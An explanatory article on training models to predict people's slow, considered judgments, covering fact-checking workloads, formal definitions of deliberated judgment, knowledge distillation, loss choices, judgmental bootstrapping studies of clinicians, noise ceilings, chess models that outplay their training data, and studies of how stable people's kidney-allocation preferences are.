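# Distilling Human Judgment into Learned Models

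## What it means to train a model on considered judgments

Training a model on considered judgments means teaching it to reproduce answers that people reach slowly. A person or a panel spends minutes, hours or days on each of a limited set of questions. The model then learns from these answers to predict what the same people would say about new questions. The methods suit problems where a trustworthy answer takes real work, such as whether a politician's claim is accurate, how good a research paper is, or what a doctor would advise after a full examination. They draw on statistics and on techniques for compressing neural networks. Part of the interest in them comes from AI safety, where some researchers hope to build systems that decide as a careful person would.

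Fact-checking shows why people would want such a model. Software made by the British organisation Full Fact processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday from news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media, and a classifier narrows these to tens of thousands worth a look. Checking them is far slower. Kate Wilkinson, a product manager there, told Poynter (2022) that one fact-check can take 15 minutes or two weeks, depending on how easy the data are to find. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that harder claims usually take several hours or days. Full Fact (2025) says its team can go through only a tiny fraction of what politicians and newspapers put out.

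The delay has consequences. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) followed 63 narratives that fact-checkers did eventually cover. The median first fact-check came four days after the narrative appeared on X, when 79% of the posts about it were already up. (Some of those four days went on noticing the story and choosing it, so the figure is not a measure of working time.)

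### Judges and their answers

The *judge* is the person or panel whose answers the model is trained to predict. Fact-checking desks often act as a panel. In *Show Me the Work*, an interview study of ten professionals (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), a Polish fact-checker said that everyone on his team has to agree before an article appears. A *considered judgment* is the answer a judge gives after thinking, research or discussion, also called a *slow judgment* when the time spent is what matters. A *quick judgment* is the answer the same person gives to the same question within seconds. A *learned judge* is a model trained to predict a judge's answers.

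*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) defines quick judgments as those that take up to about 30 seconds. It classifies judgments by time and use of outside information, not by the mental process involved, so fast mental arithmetic still counts as quick. Ought, the research organisation that worked with them, gives an example of a slower judgment on its project page *Predicting Slow Judgments*. In 2012, Mitt Romney claimed that as governor of Massachusetts he had actually cut the state government and not just slowed its growth. Anyone can guess in seconds whether this is true, but being confident takes research, and Ought estimates that a single judgment of this sort could take five hours.

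Learning from examples is appealing because judges find it hard to write down their own procedure. Several of the fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed struggled to explain how they got from evidence to verdict, and one spoke of instinct, though when pressed they pointed to the evidence. The interviews also show that a training set can lose detail. Two interviewees valued labels such as "half-true" for their clarity but thought they could oversimplify the facts, and some organisations publish a sentence or two instead. Training a model only on labels leaves out the qualifications those sentences can contain.

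### A stricter definition

A considered judgment is only the view a person held when they stopped thinking, and another hour or an awkward question from a colleague might have changed it. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) sets a stricter standard. It starts from a set of propositions on which a person wants to take a stance, together with all the arguments that bear on them. An argument *supports* a proposition when the person thinks she should accept the proposition if the argument holds. One argument *trumps* another when she thinks it makes the other ineffective. Her view of which arguments trump others may change with her mood or with what she has recently heard, so the framework allows for many "perspectives" that she might take.

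The definitions then follow in order:

- An argument is *decisive* if no argument trumps it from any perspective.
- A proposition is *justifiable* if at least one decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition is *untenable* if every argument for it meets a decisive argument that trumps it from all perspectives.
- The person's *deliberated judgment* is the set of justifiable propositions.

Their example is tomorrow's weather. A man accepts the argument "it will rain, because the forecast predicts rain" until he recalls that forecasts are often wrong, an objection that trumps the argument. He would also accept that forecasts are right more often than wrong, which trumps the objection, and nothing trumps this reply. The short argument is therefore not decisive, but a longer one that includes the reply can be. If it is, the claim that it will rain belongs to his deliberated judgment, even if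 he would deny it now because he has not heard the longer argument.

The standards are the person's own, and they may allow more than one answer. If two equally credible forecasts disagree and he has nothing else to go on, "rain" and "no rain" may both be justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard base the idea of a deliberated judgment on the "reflective equilibrium" of the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, a settled opinion that new considerations no longer change. How demanding the idea is depends on which arguments count. On a pragmatic reading, only arguments available around the time of the decision count, and the deliberated judgment can change as new ones appear. On an idealistic reading, arguments that nobody has thought of yet also count, and the deliberated judgment never changes.

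Nobody can watch a person consider every perspective, so her deliberated judgment cannot be observed directly. But an analyst can build a model of the arguments and question her about it. The model passes if she agrees that its arguments support the propositions it links them to, if it contains a reply she accepts to each objection she finds convincing, and if it contains a rebuttal she accepts to any argument for a proposition it leaves out. Cailloux and Meinard prove that a model which passes has captured her deliberated judgment, under four conditions. First, she may waver about whether one argument trumps another only if some further argument trumps the first. Second, if a decisive argument always defeats an objection to some argument, there must be a repaired version of that argument that escapes the objection. Third, no argument may face infinitely many objections. Fourth, no chain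 of objections may be infinite or circular.

The wavering condition looks the most doubtful, since a judge may waver because of a bad mood rather than an argument, and the paper goes on to look for weaker conditions. The test is also limited in practice because it covers all the relevant arguments, while the analyst has only those she could find. Even so, the framework exposes a gap in ordinary training data, which records judges' verdicts but almost never how they responded to counterarguments.

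### Distillation, from networks to people

The word *distillation* comes from work on making neural networks smaller. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) noted in *Model compression* that the most accurate predictors were often ensembles, hundreds or thousands of models voting together, which took too much storage and time for many uses. They trained one small model to imitate the ensemble. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, by Ba and Caruana, describes passing unlabelled data through the large model, collecting its scores, and training the small model on those scores instead of the original labels. Ba and Caruana point out that a perfect mimic makes exactly the same mistakes as the large model.

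*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) named the method and gave an account of why it works. A trained network assigns a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. It might give an image of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and the ratio between the two carries information about how the network generalises. Training a second network to match these probabilities, called *soft targets*, teaches it more per example than the correct label alone. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. In a further test, the experimenters removed every 3 from the examples used to train the smaller network. It still identified 98.6% of the 3s in the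 test set after they corrected its overall tendency to predict 3 too rarely.

Here, distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the outcome of a person's slow thinking. Ought uses the word in this sense for one half of a larger scheme, in which the model also helps the person judge. The analogy with distilling one network into another is a good one, but a person can label far fewer examples. Ba and Caruana had their ensemble label just over a million images for one small network. At five hours a label, a person would need about 2,600 working years to do the same. On a speech task, where they had no additional recordings to label, their small networks never matched the ensemble, which they attributed to the shortage of data. People also tend to give a single verdict rather than the full set of probabilities a network gives.

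### What the judge would say, and what is true

Suppose that a fact-checker spends four hours on the claim that more than seven million patients are on a hospital waiting list. She rates it true based on an official table, but misses a footnote stating that the table counts cases, and some patients have several. (Full Fact says it has seen this confusion well over 50 times.) If a colleague had pointed out the footnote, she would have changed her verdict to false. Suppose also that some hospitals failed to report their patients, that nobody has noticed, and that the real number of patients is above seven million after all.

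A model could be trained to predict the judge's answer, the answer she would give after ideal reflection, or whether the claim is in fact true. Here, the judge would say "true", but after ideal reflection, with every available argument in front of her, she would say "false". The claim is in fact true, though for reasons unconnected with hers.

A model trained on a person's past verdicts is meant to predict what that person would say, and researchers can test it against verdicts they held back from training. Testing whether the model's verdicts are true requires an independent way to find out the truth. No dataset records what the person would conclude after ideal reflection, so researchers can only approximate it, for example by giving the person more time or a determined opponent. Some judgments may have no independent fact to match, such as a student's rating of a lecture, which depends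 partly on what the student wants from it.

Labels treated as ground truth are often another judge's opinion. In one task, Evans and colleagues used verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, as the correct answers, though they noted that such a verdict is itself an especially slow judgment by an expert. Their stated aim was to predict each participant's own slow judgment. A model can predict PolitiFact's verdicts well and the participant's judgments badly, or the reverse. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two it was measured against.

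### What the training loss teaches

Training adjusts a model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the recorded answers. When those answers conflict, the choice of loss determines what the model learns. Suppose 60% of the answers to a yes-or-no question are yes. We code yes as 1 and no as 0, and call the model's output q.

Squared error is the square of the gap between the model's output q and each answer. If 60% of the answers are 1 and the rest are 0, the average loss is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is smallest at q = 0.6, the mean of the answers. Cross-entropy treats q as the probability that the answer is 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed answer. The average is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is also smallest at q = 0.6. Both losses are smallest at the same q because the mean of answers coded 0 and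 1 is the share of 1s, which determines the whole distribution.

Squared error and cross-entropy train a model toward different predictions when the scale has more than two marks. If 60% of a panel gives a research paper 5 out of 5 and the other 40% gives it 1, squared error trains the model to predict 3.4, a mark that nobody gave. Cross-entropy over the five possible marks trains it to predict a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1, which preserves the panel's disagreement.

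Many datasets store only the majority answer, so they record the yes-or-no question as a plain yes, just as they would if 99 people in 100 agreed. Either loss then pushes q towards 1. At q = 0.99, the model's average cross-entropy on people's actual answers is 1.85, against 0.67 at q = 0.6. Training on single answers, without reducing them to a majority, avoids this without a poll on every question. It has the same effect on average across many similar questions, though with few labels a flexible model may memorise each one.

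When the teacher is a network, the student can also be trained to match its *logits*, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities, which can't be obtained from a person. Ba and Caruana got their best results by applying squared error to the teacher's logits.

Judges often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. The usual model for such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

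P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of A and B. Let three draft fact-checks have the scores A = 1.099, B = 0.693 and C = 0. Raising e to these powers gives 3, 2 and 1. The judge then prefers A to B with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, B to C with probability 2/3, and A to C with probability 3/4. If the judge had never compared A with C, the other two comparisons would have been enough to predict the result.

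Training fits the scores by minimising the cross-entropy of the recorded choices. In a learned judge, a network computes each score from the text, so it can also score drafts that no one has compared. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The formula cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Majority labels also cause a problem here, because if A beats B in every recorded comparison, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite.

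### Uses, and two recurring difficulties

A learned judge can answer questions directly, for instance by giving a provisional verdict on each incoming claim. It can also grade answers from other sources, and it is called a *reward model* when its scores are used to train another model. It can also be part of a larger training process, such as one in which people use the current model to reach better judgments and the next model learns from those judgments.

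All of these uses face a shortage of labels. *Fact-check? (2026)* draws on 118,112 claims that 39 organisations checked in English between 1995 and 2025. Full Fact's software finds tens of thousands of candidate claims on a single weekday, so it would pass that total within a few weeks, though many would be repeats.

The other difficulty is that the model will meet cases unlike the ones it learned from, a mismatch called *distribution shift*. Fact-checkers select claims deliberately. Full Fact considers how prominent a claim is, how often people repeat it and how much harm it could do. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing claims by likely harm, which fact-checkers on three continents have tried since 2024. Such selection is a sensible use of limited time, but it produces an archive in which only 8% of the verdicts are "true". Wisconsin Watch,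 an outlet in the same collection that answers readers' questions, reached "true" in 73.7% of its checks. A model that had learned never to predict "true" would lose little accuracy on the whole archive but would get most of Wisconsin Watch's questions wrong.

Evans and colleagues expected this kind of trouble, warning that models which do reasonably well on most cases may make large errors on demanding ones or on inputs chosen to fool them. Ought hoped for *calibration*, a match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, even on unfamiliar questions. The model could then pass questions where its confidence was low back to a person.

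## Modelling one judge: noise is removed, mistakes are kept

A perfect mimic repeats all of the original's mistakes, as Ba and Caruana noted of neural networks, but an imperfect one can be more accurate than the original if what it fails to copy is mostly noise. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s as *judgmental bootstrapping*, which means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated way of resampling data.) Most of the psychologists' models were weighted sums.

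### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each clinician had rated the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg could check the ratings against the patients' existing diagnoses, which were all clearly either psychosis or neurosis.

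For each clinician, he ran a regression that predicted the clinician's own ratings from the 11 scores. The model's rating of a patient was the sum of the patient's scores, weighted by the regression's 11 weights. Although the regressions didn't use the diagnoses, the typical model's ratings correlated .31 with them, compared with .28 for the typical clinician's, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

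Goldberg's explanation was that boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction lead clinicians to rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and this variation can only lower their accuracy. A weighted sum always gives the same profile the same rating.

### The lens model equation

A formula that psychologists worked out in 1964, the *lens model equation*, shows when the model will be more accurate. It requires two regressions on the same 11 scores, one predicting the clinician's ratings and the other predicting the diagnoses. Each regression splits its target into a weighted sum of the scores and a remainder. Four correlations then describe the situation:

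- Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is high when the clinician applies a fixed set of weights consistently.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how much any weighted sum of these scores could achieve.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the clinician weighs the scores roughly as the facts warrant.
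- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is above zero when the clinician picks up something true that a weighted sum leaves out, such as a telling pattern across several scores.

To derive the equation, rescale the ratings and the diagnoses so that both have a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is then equal to their covariance. The two weighted sums have standard deviations of Rₛ and Rₑ, and the two remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₛ²) and √(1 − Rₑ²). The remainder from a least-squares regression is uncorrelated with every score in the regression, and so with both weighted sums. Only two terms survive, and the clinician's accuracy rₐ is

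rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The model consists of the clinician's weighted sum alone. Leaving out the remainder removes the second term. Converting the covariance back to a correlation means dividing by the weighted sum's standard deviation, Rₛ, which cancels the Rₛ in the first term. The model's accuracy is therefore rₘ = G·Rₑ, and its advantage over the clinician is

rₘ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

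The first term is the accuracy that the clinician loses by departing from a fixed set of weights, and the second is the valid insight in those departures. Over all 861 patients, Goldberg's averages were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. The model's accuracy is .68 × .46, or .31. The clinician's accuracy is .31 × .77 = .24 from the fixed weights plus .08 × .89 × .64 = .05 from the departures, or .29 in total. The measured figure was .28, slightly different because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people. Replacing the clinician with the model therefore gains about .07 in accuracy from consistency and loses about .05 from insight.

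Meehl had thought this task would suit human judges, because clinicians believed that psychosis showed up in patterns across the profile that simple addition would miss. The value of C suggests that they read some of these patterns correctly, but not well enough to make up for their inconsistency. In one group of 181 patients, however, C was .19 and the typical clinician outperformed the typical model, scoring .20 against .13.

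Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. This average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model fitted to it correlated .33. Averaging cancelled most of the clinicians' random errors, which raised Rₛ to .89 and left little inconsistency for a model to remove. It also raised C to .13, presumably because patterns that many clinicians noticed remained after the errors cancelled. With G at .72, the equation shows that replacing the average with the model gains .04 from consistency and loses .05 in insight.

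Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling them, but it takes more work because every clinician has to rate every patient. The best single model did better still, at .43, but without the diagnoses he had no reliable way to tell which clinician to model. The clinicians whom a weighted sum predicted best were no more accurate than the rest. He suggested that when time is short, one could model either the clinicians' average rating or the clinician who agreed with it most.

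### How few cases are enough

Goldberg first fitted and tested each model on the same 861 patients, which might have made the models look more accurate than they were. He then fitted them on part of the sample and compared each with the clinician it modelled on the rest. Models fitted on half the patients were more accurate than the clinicians in 86% of comparisons, the same share as before. The share fell to 79% for models fitted on a seventh of the patients and to 72% for those fitted on a tenth (86 patients). The models' average gain in accuracy over the clinicians fell only from .03 to .02.

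He then tried even smaller samples, using 200 patients from the setting where the clinicians had been most accurate. When he fitted the models on all 200, all 29 did better than their clinicians. When he fitted them on 50, they did better in 86% of comparisons on the remaining patients. With 33 patients, or three for each weight, they did better in 62%, by an average of only .01.

These numbers are encouraging when judgments are slow to make. If each judgment took five hours, as Ought estimated for some political claims, 33 would take about a month of full-time work. But Goldberg's models had only 11 weights to fit, and someone had already reduced each patient to 11 relevant numbers. A model that reads raw text has to learn far more from each label.

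### Results in other fields

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model statistics for 259 task settings from 78 papers. Judges' accuracy averaged .55, and the estimated accuracy of their models, G·Rₑ, averaged .64. The difference probably overstates the practical gain. The estimate is calculated from the lens model equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth accept that a real test of a model requires new cases. Most of the settings were laboratory experiments. Where a paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth often assumed it was zero, which removes the only term that can make the judge more accurate than the model.

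They found that models had less of an advantage when the judges were experienced and when they had to find or estimate the relevant facts themselves. Both conditions are common in slow judgment. For example, a fact-checker spends much of her time looking for evidence, which is the hardest part of her work, and a model that receives only the evidence she found does not do that part.

A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), covered 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models. It excluded studies in which judges could learn from feedback, because people rarely get feedback in practice. On average, the model's correlation with the right answer was .07 higher than the judge's (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). Kaufmann and Wittmann report gains in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their list of results has only 35 positive values, with six zeros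 and 11 negative values.

The failures have no obvious common cause. Models did worse than clinicians and students at estimating IQ from Rorschach inkblot results, by .14 to .19. They also did worse than managers at predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed, and worse than polygraph examiners at detecting lies. They made no difference to forecasts of temperature and rainfall. The gains in one study of only eight students were .73 and .67, far larger than any others in the collection.

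Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected the figures for measurement error and other distortions in a subset of 31 studies. This raised the average gain from .07 to .23, and they regard the corrected figure as more accurate. However, it estimates the gain with better measurements, and a clinic has to use the measurements it has, so .07 is the safer guide to what a user would gain. Novices gained more than experts from being replaced before the correction (.12 against .03), but experts gained more after it (.22 against .17).

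### Crude weights do as well

Even if a model is more accurate than the judge, the regression may not have extracted the judge's expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this with made-up weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan chose only the sign of each weight, so that a higher score counted in the sensible direction, and drew its size at random. They built 10,000 such models for each of five tasks. They also tried weighting every score equally, after putting all the scores on a common scale.

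| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
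| Value of ellipses in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

On average, random weights did about as well as the weights derived from judges, and equal weights did better than both in every task. The ellipse result is striking because the experimenters had set the ellipses' values by multiplying features in pairs, so the true values were not a weighted sum of the features.

Dawes explains this by pointing out that weighted sums are not very sensitive to their exact weights. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80. Nearly any weights with the right signs will therefore rank people in a similar order. In his view, experts are good at choosing which variables to consider and knowing whether each predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them into one judgment.

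Dawes's results weaken the case for bootstrapping as a way to capture expert policy, at least where the inputs are a few well-chosen numbers. They also suggest using equal weights when labels are scarce. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per score to do better than equal weights on new cases. With 33 patients and 11 scores, it might be wiser to ask a clinician whether each score should count positively or negatively, then add them up accordingly.

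Sometimes the choice of model matters more. Dawes knew of one published failure of bootstrapping, a study in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg later noticed that many of the financial ratios in the study had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers, whereas before, 77% of the officers had beaten their models.

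### The mistakes that remain

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser stated the main limit of modelling a judge in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes. If judges share a misconception about how much a piece of information is worth, a model of their decisions will also give it the wrong weight. In the lens model equation, this kind of error lowers G, which affects both the judge and the model and can't be raised by perfect consistency.

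In Goldberg's data, removing inconsistency raised the typical clinician's accuracy from .28 to .31. Replacing the clinician's weights with weights fitted to the actual diagnoses would have raised it to .46. So modelling the clinician achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement, and most of the rest required knowing the diagnoses.

Whether a model reproduces a judge's error depends on how regularly she makes it. Suppose a fact-checker is sometimes tired and misses the footnote saying that a hospital table counts cases, not patients. A model of her verdicts may smooth out these scattered lapses. If she has never understood the footnote, she will misread the table every time, and the model will learn to do the same. Averaging her verdicts with her colleagues' would help if she alone misunderstood it, but if the whole office did, the average would be wrong too.

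A judge's stable errors can hide a lot of useful information, as a study of Hodgkin's disease described by Dawes shows. Doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression fitted to survival times could predict survival from the features the same doctors had coded. For what appear to be the same data, Kaufmann and Wittmann list a model of the doctors' ratings as .01 less accurate than the doctors themselves. The features contained useful information that a model trained to imitate the ratings could not recover.

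### The noise ceiling

Noise in a judge's answers also limits how well a model can appear to perform. The *noise ceiling* is the best match any model can reach with a judge who does not always repeat the same answer. The judge's *reliability* is the correlation between her answers to the same questions on two occasions. If each answer is a stable part T plus a random slip E, and the slips are unrelated to T and to each other, then reliability equals the share of the variance in her answers that comes from T.

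No model can predict the slips, so the best possible model outputs T. The correlation between T and her actual answers is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which equals the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is .64, the highest correlation a model can reach is .80. A model that reaches .76 therefore has little left to learn about this judge, even though its correlation is well below 1. It would also predict her new answers better than her own earlier answers do, since those correlate only .64 with the new ones.

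The estimate depends on the slips being independent. A judge who remembers her first answers will repeat them, which makes her look more reliable than she is and sets the ceiling too high. Her answers may also differ because she learned something in between, in which case she has changed her mind rather than slipped.

The same arithmetic shows how much accuracy a model could gain by removing noise. Goldberg imagines a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre whose ratings of callers correlate .40 with what happens, and he asks whether anyone could raise this to .50 without collecting outcomes. If her reliability were .64, a model that captured T perfectly would reach .50, because .40 divided by .80 (the square root of .64) is .50.

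A high match with the judge still doesn't show that the judge is right. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained models on 18,937 child custody rulings from French appeal courts. Models of individual judges reached F1 scores as high as 92.85%, where F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A single model of all the judges reached 82.63%, even though it had 20 to 100 times as many examples. Neither score measures whether the rulings were good for the children. Pooling helped Goldberg's clinicians because he was measuring accuracy against diagnoses, but Zambrano was predicting what a particular judge would decide, so pooling lost useful information about how the judges differed.

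Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, also modelled court judges one at a time and found that small, readable formulas could capture their decisions. They propose looking closely at the cases where a judge departs from the formula. In the lens model, those departures are the remainder, which may contain slips, valid insight or both, and a person has to review the cases to find out which.

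### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A neural network can remove noise in a similar way, but it may need an extra step. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in chess games from the site Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks then played Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. The 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

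They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. At a temperature of 1, a well-trained network chooses each move as often as the players did, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that at this temperature, if every player is equally represented, the network cannot outperform the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. Near a temperature of 0, the network plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

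Suppose that players find the best move in some position half the time and otherwise pick one of ten other moves at random. A network that copies their move frequencies does the same. A network that always plays their most common move finds the best move every time, because each alternative has a probability of only 5%. This works even with data from a single player who makes random errors, which is close to Goldberg's case. His regressions needed no temperature setting because a weighted sum gives one fixed rating per profile, whereas a network trained with cross-entropy learns the whole distribution of answers.

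Voting can also make play worse. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, the exact copy makes it 60% of the time and the low-temperature network makes it every time. Overall, though, the chess networks played better at low temperature, mostly because of large improvements in a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature of the network trained on the weakest players raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions.

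The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random errors. Consistent with this, the stronger players' moves were less varied, though the measurement covered only common positions, which excluded most of the middlegame. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows that a model can remove errors, and gives no evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Whether a strong model can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows is a separate question.

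*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the conditions more closely with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The experiment favoured voting because wrong answers were scattered at random, so the right answer only had to be more common than each wrong one. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

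They also describe how a model can improve on its sources even when most of them are wrong. If people write mainly about what they understand, the training data on each topic comes mostly from those who know it. A model trained on two experts can surpass both only if each tends to contribute more on the questions where he or she is the more accurate of the two. A model of one judge cannot benefit from this, because it has no data from anyone else on that judge's weak subjects.

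Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI models that vote on answers to mathematics problems, gives the effective number of voters as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = .3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes can count as more than about 3.3. Among the 15 AI models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote could not be used to tell which one.

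## Judges who change their minds or disagree

Goldberg's regressions gave each clinician one fixed set of weights, so any departure from those weights had to be treated as a mistake or an insight. But a judge may also change her weights as she sees more cases, and members of a panel may each use different weights. Either way, a model has no single answer to predict.

### One person, asked repeatedly

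Some of the most direct measurements come from surveys about who should receive a donated kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, described two fictional patients at a time and asked which should get the only kidney available. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and their time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 pairs, and people could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 people in one study and 52 in another who answered at least half of the questions.

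For each repeated pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people went against their own usual choice. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, at most 1% of answers did so. On pairs that divided participants, 10% to 14% did, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%. This measure makes people look more consistent than asking each question twice would. If someone departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will conflict about 24% of the time (2 × .14 × .86). Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

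In the larger study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste does not seem to be the cause. For one of the pairs, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People changed their answers most often when a Bradley-Terry model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. This is awkward for training because close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another.

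These are all quick judgments in the sense used by Evans and colleagues, since the typical answer took well under ten seconds. Someone who spent an hour on each pair might waver less, or might waver more if she found good arguments for both patients.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in people's overall approach. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions from two models of the same person matched on 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some mismatch is inevitable when a model is fitted to only 60 answers, so the researchers estimated how much by inventing a judge who applied a fixed list of rules without error. Predictions from models of this judge's sessions matched 89% of the time.

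Real people were less consistent than a fixed rule (80% versus 89%), but this does not show that they changed their rules, because random slips would also make the session models diverge. The small difference between 80% and 73% is also hard to interpret, because the comparisons between people used models trained on all of a person's sessions, which should be less noisy than models of a single session. The true gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others may therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

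In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, 6% to 20% of answers went against the person's usual choice, depending on the pair. People's answers were most stable when nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

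To measure the effect on learned judges, the researchers trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. They also split people at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and again on how well models of their separate sessions agreed. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

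Much of that gap may be unavoidable, since the noise ceiling is lower for people who answer the same question differently when asked again. Keswani and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. If people only made random slips at a steady rate, the networks' error would be high but would stay steady. For people who were unstable on both measures, the error rose with the number of questions answered since training in three of the four comparisons, so their way of deciding was probably drifting as well.

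### A slip or a change of mind

Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients six times. Ann chooses patient A three times and then patient B three times. Ben alternates, also choosing each patient three times. The stability score ignores the order of the answers, so both get 50%, the lowest possible score. A model trained on all six answers gives each person a 50% chance of choosing A next time. This seems right for Ben, but Ann appears to have changed her mind, and a model that gave more weight to recent answers would predict B.

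Even a clear trend can be hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same recorded choices. Keswani and colleagues found that their steadiest participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The earlier answers are better training data if these participants grew tired and fell back on whatever mattered most to them, but they may instead have worked out what mattered by making the choices, which would make the later answers better.

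The erratic participants used many features throughout. If their views were still forming, a developer should keep asking questions and train on the later answers. If they preferred to weigh each case afresh, training on their current answers is reasonable, but the developer should show them where they contradicted themselves. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that a person may also think two patients have equally good claims and be happy to pick either. A prediction of 50% then describes her view correctly, though the patients will care a great deal which one she picks.

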